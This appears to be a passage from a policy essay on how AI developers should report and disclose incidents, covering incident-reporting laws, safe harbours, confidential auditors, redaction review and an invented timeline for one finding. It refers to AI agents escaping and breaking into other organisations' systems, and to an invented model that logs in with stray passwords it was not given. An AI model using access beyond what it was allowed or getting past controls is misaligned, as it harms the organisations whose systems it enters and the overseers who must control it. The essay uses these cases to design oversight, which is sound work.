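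Australia's plans raise the same issue. In early October the government hoped to introduce legislation by the end of the year that would require AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber security and intelligence agency. The think tank digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (ASPI, 2026) mentions no duty to tell anyone else. Such a law should prevent another case in which a victim goes 29 days without being told. The agency, the victim or the company would still decide whether the Australian public heard about the next break-in.

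### Safe harbours for companies

SAFE has no formal safe harbour. TinyFish's unsigned newsletter *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The newsletter points out that a plaintiff could demand the prompts and logs that a member had preserved for the exchange. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the draft, and the three developers behind most of the known break-ins had not joined.

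Kolt and colleagues suggested two ways to make participation more attractive. A law could protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. If the scheme were voluntary, developers could instead pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in instalments as long as they participated in good faith. For example, a company might deposit $10 million and recover $2 million a year for five years. The deposit gives a company a reason to keep reporting after a bad year, but only if someone can tell when the company has stopped reporting.

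In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents escaped. His doubt seems reasonable if immunity means that victims cannot sue. Hugging Face did nothing to cause the breach, and it is hard to see why it should give up its right to sue so that OpenAI would be more candid.

A narrower safe harbour would waive only a regulator's penalties, as the FAA does for pilots. In California this would currently have little effect, because SB 53 does not punish a developer merely for having an incident. A waiver would matter more if a law penalised unsafe testing. Lawmakers could then waive the penalty only if the developer reported on time, repaired the fault and published an account. They could exclude recklessness and repeated failures, since the FAA's lenience towards Southwest let the airline keep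 disclosing similar violations.

### Auditors as confidential readers

An auditor can examine a developer's confidential information and publish conclusions without revealing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they may benefit professionally if such audits are adopted.

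Suppose the developer in the invented case claims that its model uses only the passwords a task supplies. The auditor reads the logs on the company's premises, under a non-disclosure agreement, and finds the nine log-ins. It publishes its conclusion that the evidence contradicts the claim, along with the model version, the kinds of task and the access the auditor had. The board and perhaps a regulator receive the full report, including the file that triggered the behaviour. Once the developer retrains the model, the published conclusion lapses until the auditor checks again. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire whenever a key assumption no longer holds.

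The public also needs to know how much an auditor could have missed. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which the authors recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor has more access and looks at the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the authors do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. A developer could therefore receive a favourable conclusion today even if it had hidden something important.

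The developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can dismiss it, so an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to soften bad news. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers can already strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, although the investigators contradicted part of its account.

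Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers. They also propose standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and AI companies. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would then have something to lose by being too lenient as well as by being too strict.

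None of this removes the developer's power as a customer. The authors call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One possibility is a levy on all developers, which a public body would use to pay auditors it appoints for fixed terms. The developer could then complain about an auditor but not replace it. Developers would lose some control over who sees their secrets, and the public body would need enough expertise to choose well.

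A developer might also commission an audit and suppress an unfavourable result, as drug companies have done with failed trials. Announcing each audit at the start, with a date for the conclusion, would let outsiders notice if the result never appeared. The accord that President Trump and AI companies signed in September covers external audits and may increase demand for auditors, but it is voluntary, so it cannot by itself prevent a developer from ending an audit that is going badly.

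### Who reviews the redactions?

A publication deadline achieves little if the developer can redact whatever it likes. California leaves redaction to the developer, while the European Medicines Agency decides whether to accept the redactions a drug company proposes. AI safety reporting needs something closer to the European arrangement, though it is not obvious who should review the redactions.

The agency that receives the confidential report already understands the case, but it may have something to hide, such as the 36 hours that OpenAI's email spent unopened in a Services Australia inbox. An auditor knows the technical details but may depend on the developer for income. A judge is independent of both, but courts are slow and most judges would need expert help to assess a method for attacking a model. A small panel with security clearance, appointed for fixed terms and separate from the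 agency, would avoid the worst of these problems but would require creating another institution.

Whoever reviews redaction requests should rule on each passage separately. The developer would have to state what harm publication could cause, and for how long. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual mistakes in an audit but not influence its conclusions, and the same limit would suit redactions. Publishing the number of refused requests would also let outsiders see whether the reviewer ever rejects one.

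### One finding through a layered scheme

A law could combine these elements so that each group learns what it needs at a different time. The dates and rules in the following scheme are invented for illustration. In this scheme, the developer's testers confirm the nine log-ins on Monday 1 March 2027, before the model's general release. The last column covers the laws of California, New York and the European Union.

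| Date | Step | What the recipient learns | Does current law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Notice to the two companies with early access | The model may use stray passwords; remove them from its files | No |
| 5 March | Confidential report to a public body that cannot fine developers | The developer's name, the logs, the test and what remains unknown | No, although a summary might reach California if the runs were part of a catastrophic-risk assessment |
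| 8 March | Public notice | The developer, the general kind of behaviour, the date of the report and when the account is due | No |
| 5 April | Public account with reviewed redactions | What happened, how often, what the developer did, and why any passage is missing | No, although California may require a summary of the results at release |
| 3 June | Public update on repairs | The results of repeating the test | No |
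| January 2028 | Annual totals | Reports received, notices and accounts published, deadlines missed and redactions refused | Not for this finding; California's totals cover only critical safety incidents |

The report on 5 March need only describe what the developer saw, and the developer can add the cause later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the developer is expected to have found the root cause by then. The public notice comes after the two companies have had nearly a week to act. If naming the model would reveal a product that competitors don't know about, the notice could use a code name until release.

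In March the developer asks to redact five things from its account. The reviewer agrees to remove the password and the customer's source code permanently. It lets the developer withhold the file that provokes the log-ins until October, when the developer must ask again. It refuses to remove the figure of 9 in 300, because customers need it and attackers gain little from it. It also refuses to remove an engineer's warning from February that managers had ignored, because the warning, though embarrassing, would not help anyone break into a computer.

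In June the developer publishes the results of another 300 runs after retraining, with two log-ins. The results suggest an improvement but are not conclusive, because if retraining had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Readers would not have known about this uncertainty if the developer had said only that it had "addressed the issue".

The annual totals let outsiders check the public body. If it received 48 confidential reports during the year but only 45 public notices appeared, anyone could ask about the other three, even if their details had to remain secret.

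Current law would do more if the second machine had belonged to a real company and the breach were serious. A developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report the breach to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute, it would then have to send the authorities updates every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Europe would therefore already have most of the confidential half of the scheme, but the notice on 8 March and the account on 5 April would still be voluntary.

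The scheme's main practical difficulty is volume. If ten developers each reported 50 findings a year, the reviewer would have to rule on about ten accounts a week, many of them long and technical. A threshold would reduce the load. For example, the scheme could require a full account only when a model got past a control meant to stop it, and a line in the annual totals for everything else. Developers would then argue about which side of the threshold a finding fell on. The public body could settle those arguments from the confidential reports, provided developers had to report findings below the threshold too.
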